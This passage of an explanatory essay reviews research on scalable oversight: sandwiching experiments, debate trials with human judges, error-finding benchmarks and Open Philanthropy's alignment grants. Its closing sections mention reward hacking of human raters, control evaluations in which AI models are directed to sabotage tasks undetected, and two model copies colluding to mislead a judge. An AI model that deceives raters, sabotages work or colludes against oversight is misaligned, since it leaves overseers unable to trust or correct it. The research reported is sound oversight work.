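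Letting people decide those 280 cases raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. This cut errors from about 236 to 167.

Showing people the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence did not help, and they did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Seeing an argument for each possible verdict avoided this problem but did not improve accuracy. Seeing evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This fits the freelancers' difficulty in checking an answer they had already read.

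The 91.3% is probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off after it gave some of the best results on these same sentences. People from earlier rounds could also take part again, so practice may explain part of the gain from showing evidence. In a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%, and showing evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing practised raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

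### Asking users what they want

Jain and colleagues argue that people will keep an advantage on questions about human preferences, where people are by definition more accurate than an AI. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that relies on this advantage. It applied the sandwiching design to requirements documents, which tell programmers what a website must do.

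A user starts with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site. An AI agent breaks the project into a tree of small topics and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. The user can also say they don't care or don't know. The agent summarises each reply, revises the remaining topics to fit, and then passes everything to a model that writes the document.

Zhou and colleagues built 37 test cases from real websites. For each case, one AI wrote detailed requirements to represent what the user wanted, another played the user, and a third scored each document by the share of requirements it met. With GPT-5, the method scored 0.670, compared with 0.503 for ordinary conversation and 0.481 for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which worked from the initial request alone. The 54% improvement they report is the relative gain over ordinary conversation for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which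 rose from 0.359 to 0.554. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method scored 0.618, barely above the 0.597 that Anthropic's tool Claude Code scored without asking the user anything.

They also trained a smaller agent on the simulated users' reactions, with a penalty each time a user answered "don't care". Its average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536, or to 0.559 when the reward also measured how well it met the hidden requirements. This experiment was still closer to Cotra's design than the chat experiments, because the non-expert's feedback changed the model itself.

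The evidence from real people is limited. One non-expert completed ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions. Human judges also gave higher scores to websites built from the method's documents than to those built without the method. But the simulated users had a complete set of requirements, whereas real customers often discover what they want only after seeing a first version. The researchers call the documents "expert-level" but did not compare them with any written by experts. Even with GPT-5, the documents missed about a third of the requirements.

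### When models catch up with the experts

As models improve, sandwiching experiments run out of experts who outperform the model. The two participants whom Bowman and colleagues excluded would count as non-experts next to a model that scored 95%, but experts who scored 90% could not reliably mark that model's work. If the questions had two options and errors were independent, the experts and the model would disagree on 14% of questions, and the model would be right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. An experimenter who trusted the experts would count every disagreement as a failure by the model.

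The gain from combining a person's knowledge with a model's answers also shrinks as the model improves. By the formula *k*(1 − *m*), someone who knows 43% of the answers (*k*) adds about 18 points to a model that is right 57% of the time (*m*), but only about 4 points to one that is right 90% of the time. If the model correctly answers every question the person can, the gain is zero. Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage in Anthropic's experiment to fade for this reason.

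On short factual questions, there is already little room to improve on AI models' scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% in the trial by Carro and colleagues, so even a perfect expert could beat it by only 7 points. The trial does not show that the model beats specialists, since only non-experts took part. With 100 questions, as in Anthropic's experiment, a score of 93% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a test that small could easily miss the difference between a good oversight method and a useless one.

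Researchers can keep a gap between overseers and models open artificially, as the five-minute limit did on QuALITY. The model then has an advantage in reading speed rather than understanding, and people can check its quotations against the story. Checking quotations will not work for claims that nobody can look up. Results from AI overseers also suggest that oversight gets harder as the gap widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 study that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

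Another option is to look for the cases that people still judge better than the AI, as Jain and colleagues did. This depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, because people never review its confident mistakes. In their trial, about 125 of the 167 remaining errors were on sentences where the AI's confidence was high enough for it to decide alone.

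## The grants and the research they paid for

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, dated April 2022, lists $14,459,002 in grants for all four areas of the call. Open Philanthropy raised the total to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and Good Ventures' page of the same name gives $16,604,737 after a May 2025 update. None of the three versions gives a separate figure for human feedback. The latest names 24 recipients, seven of them in Cotra's area, so an equal split would have given that area about $4.8 million. The true figure could be well above or below this, since grants vary in size and the list may be incomplete.

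Six people appear under human feedback in every version: Samuel Bowman of New York University, Greg Durrett of the University of Texas at Austin, Mohit Iyyer of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Yoav Artzi of Cornell, Victor Veitch of the University of Chicago, and Faramarz Fekri of Georgia Tech. Gabriel Recchia, whom Open Philanthropy listed without an institution, appears only in 2022. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois appears only in the two later versions. Open Philanthropy does not explain the changes.

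It also named people rather than projects, so the acknowledgments in papers are the main public evidence of what a grant paid for. This evidence is weak because researchers often have several funders and may thank Open Philanthropy without identifying the grant.

### Debate with human judges

Bowman's group at New York University ran three studies of debate, the strategy in which helpers compete before a human judge. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), came out in the same month as the grants, and its acknowledgments list other funders, so it was not a product of the call. It used stories from QuALITY, the question set that Anthropic later used for its sandwiching experiment. Freelance writers read a story and argued for one of two answers, right or wrong, with up to three quotations. Then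 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer.

The workers did best with the story and the quotations, and worst with the story alone. Adding the arguments did not clearly help, and a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments. The researchers suspected that the arguments did not help because the two writers worked separately and neither had to answer the other.

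Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this six months later in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They had writers rebut each of the original arguments. They chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, gave them up to five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. The paper has no funding statement.

Without arguments, the judges got 74.8% of the questions right and 17.5% wrong, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and rebuttals, they got 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong. Excluding abstentions, their accuracy was 81% without the debate and 78% with it. When the researchers changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure, accuracy was about 83% with or without the debate. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and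 rebuttals at more than 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing probably doesn't explain why the debate didn't help.

In both studies the judges could look at the story themselves, and a judge who can skim the source may have little use for other people's arguments about it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) showed judges only the debaters' arguments and the short passages the debaters chose to quote. Judges could also ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they liked, so debaters always had to expect another rebuttal.

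This third study began with pilots in autumn 2022, after Bowman received his grant. Michael and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy as one of several funders, but do not say which grant supported the work. They describe the design as a variant of the sandwiching that Cotra proposed in March 2021, with skilled people standing in for a powerful AI. Nineteen people took part, including 12 members of the university's debate team.

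Michael and colleagues used a comparison they call consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert who argues for a randomly assigned answer. The expert therefore argues for the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a model has learned to defend false answers convincingly.

Judges tried to maximise a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they finally gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who declares the question 50–50 at the start scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who gives the correct answer 90% scores about −0.25, while one who gives it 5% scores about −4.4, so the score heavily penalises confident mistakes. The penalty for each round stops judges from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story.

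| | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate was more accurate and quicker than consultancy, and judges saw only 3.5% of the average story. The researchers estimated that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong official answers. Consultancy was 74% accurate, but its average score was below the −1 a judge could have had by giving up at the start.

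Dishonest consultants account for much of the difference. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence.

GPT-4 was much worse at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. An opponent adds little when the judge can already catch the lies, which may be why debate had no advantage with GPT-4. The later trials with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 found a gain from AI debate, as this explanation would predict, though they used different kinds of question.

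The human result is encouraging but not very secure. The difference between 84% and 74% was only just significant (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). Consultancy started in June 2023, four months after the debates, so the judges had more practice at judging debates. Many of the mistakes in debate happened because the honest debater overlooked useful evidence. More skilled debaters would overlook less, but as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, they would also be better at defending the wrong answer.

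The three studies are consistent because they compare debate with different things. The 2022 judges had the story and didn't need the arguments, while the 2023 judges had only the arguments, and debate was compared with an adviser who was wrong half the time. The later design is more relevant to Cotra's purposes, since a rater who cannot follow a model's work usually can't check the source either. But the debaters' advantage was having read a story. A judge needs no training to follow a quotation from a science fiction story, but does need it to follow a step in a chemistry derivation.

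### Checking whether critics find the real error

A helper model can lead a rater to the right verdict with a false argument. Suppose its objection to the earlier reply about ibuprofen and lisinopril is that ibuprofen is addictive. The objection is false, but the rater correctly marks down the reply, and an experiment that counts only correct verdicts would record a success.

To detect this, researchers need wrong answers in which experts have already located the error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues assembled five sets of long answers annotated this way for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. They thank Open Philanthropy for funding but, again, do not identify the grant.

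The science set builds on GPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions that Bowman and others published in 2023 and designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. For each question, GPT-4 drafted a correct solution and a deceptive one. Twenty specialists, 17 with relevant PhDs, checked the drafts and reworked most of the deceptive ones so that a non-expert with a calculator and internet access might still believe them. The final set has 191 questions.

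Recchia and colleagues asked five AI models to decide whether a solution was flawed and, if it was, to identify the error. On the science questions, GPT-4o reached the right verdict 70% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was wider for identifying the error, which GPT-4o did in 41% of the flawed solutions and Claude in 65%.

Those figures depend on another AI model, which judged whether each description of an error matched the experts'. The location of an error can also be debatable. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini both the correct and the flawed solution, labelled as such, it identified the same first error as the experts only 74% of the time, so Claude's 65% is closer to the practical limit than it looks.

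Errors were hardest to find in arguments that reached the right conclusion. In one programming test, models read explanations that were right about whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. The best model found the fault 24% of the time, and human programmers did so 26% of the time. This is discouraging for any method that relies on raters to check reasoning, although the programmers' low score may partly reflect disagreement about what counted as the fault.

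On the medical questions, a single clinician judged 58% of solutions correctly and found 34% of the errors, while o3-mini scored 84% and 66%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors because the researchers chose mostly questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and took as correct whatever at least two of three medical opinions supported. They note that a panel might have done better than one clinician. Lojban was the only subject in which every model fell well short of the human experts, who judged 92% of sentences correctly.

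By 2025, experts had little advantage left over the best models for sandwiching experiments to use, at least on questions with fixed answers. GPQA served this purpose for less than two years. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* described leading AI agents as able to match experts on it. Question sets like GPQA are still useful because their correct answers are known. Researchers can have a non-expert or a weak model supervise a mid-level model, then check the result against the annotations.

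### Splitting claims into parts

Durrett's published work is closest to Cotra's idea of decomposition. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a paper he co-wrote, presents a data set of claims from Wikipedia, each split into smaller claims by GPT-3.5. For each smaller claim, the data set records whether the cited source supports it and which sentences do so. A sentence might correctly name the architect of a bridge but give the wrong opening date, and a single verdict on the whole sentence would not show which part was wrong. Splitting claims also made automatic checkers more accurate on several data sets.

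When a long claim is split, a part can lose the context needed to understand it. Nobody can check "it opened in 1932" without knowing which bridge "it" refers to, but adding too much context brings back the long claim that the checker was trying to avoid. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) addresses this problem. Cotra's raters would face it too, since someone has to write each small question so that it makes sense alone.

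Gunjal and Durrett credit the National Science Foundation and two US military research agencies, but not Open Philanthropy. *WiCE* matches the call's subject, but that does not show that the grant paid for it. The same is true of FActScore, a method for scoring long texts fact by fact that Iyyer and others published in 2023. Research on splitting claims also had an obvious use outside alignment, because companies and journalists want to know whether a chatbot's statements are true.

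### How well the work matched the request

The papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy address Cotra's problem directly. Michael and colleagues studied judges who knew less than the experts they were judging. Recchia's experiments on confirmation bias used non-experts and expert subjects, as Cotra had said she preferred. *FindTheFlaws* provides materials for testing helper models but doesn't test whether those models help human raters.

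None of this work fine-tuned a large language model with the improved feedback, the step Cotra listed first. The debate study used off-the-shelf GPT-4 in 163 of its 413 sessions and people in the rest. For future work, the study proposed collecting human judgments of debates on many subjects, training an AI judge to predict them, and using that judge to train the debaters by reinforcement learning. People would keep checking the AI judge as the debaters improved, in case the debaters learned to exploit its mistakes.

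These studies also did not systematically measure how each method's results change with more human labour, the other thing Cotra especially wanted. The time and money required are a likely reason. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year, from first pilots to final results, to produce 413 judgments. Repeating the experiment at ten times the size would have been beyond most university groups, and even that many judgments could easily be too few to train a model on.

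Durrett's papers are closer to general language research. They concern software that checks text against sources, which could help a rater, but they don't test whether people supervise a stronger model better with it. Open Philanthropy did not publish project titles for Artzi, Fekri, Iyyer, Kang or Veitch, so its list can't be used to estimate what share of the money went to each kind of work. The safest conclusion is that at least two of the eight recipients, Bowman and Recchia, worked on the problem Cotra described, and that their funded papers mostly tested oversight, or prepared to test it, without using it to train anything.

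### The 2025 call

Human feedback was one of four research areas in the 2021 call for proposals. In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million in five months, more than twice the total from the 2021 call. It offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and applicants could start with a 300-word summary.

No area in the new call had the same aim as Cotra's. The nearest was "reward hacking of human oversight", in which Open Philanthropy asked when AI models trick raters into giving them undeserved scores, and how serious the problem is in practice. Open Philanthropy now asked mainly for measurements, whereas Cotra had asked for remedies. The area also concerned deception of raters, which Beckstead and Bergal had separated from hers in 2021. It was not among the eight areas that Open Philanthropy starred as favourites.

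Methods such as debate did appear within a starred area, control evaluations. In these tests, one team directs AI models to sabotage a task without getting caught, and another designs the safeguards. Open Philanthropy especially wanted control evaluations of oversight methods, and one project it suggested was measuring how well human auditors work as a safeguard. Such tests are harder than the New York experiments, in which each debater tried to beat the other, because two copies of an untrustworthy model might cooperate to mislead the judge.

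Open Philanthropy gave no specific reason for dropping human feedback as an area. It said its choices leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators knew and were not a ranking of the most important research. It also expected many current safety techniques to fail once AI systems could completely outsmart people, and cited Cotra among others for the worry that capable models could deceive their overseers during training. This helps explain its interest in deception and sabotage, but it is a weaker reason to stop improving feedback, since Cotra shared the worry in 2022 and still thought sandwiching was worth doing.

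Staffing also affected what Open Philanthropy could fund between the two calls. Some months before the second call, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety research grants there, wrote in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this work over the previous year or two. When he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were surprised to find few excellent projects that were ready to fund. He was setting up a new team to add to Cotra's grantmaking. The shortage of staff and strong proposals would have made follow-up work scarce in any area, so the limited attention to human feedback in 2025 is little evidence that Open Philanthropy was disappointed with the 2022 grants.
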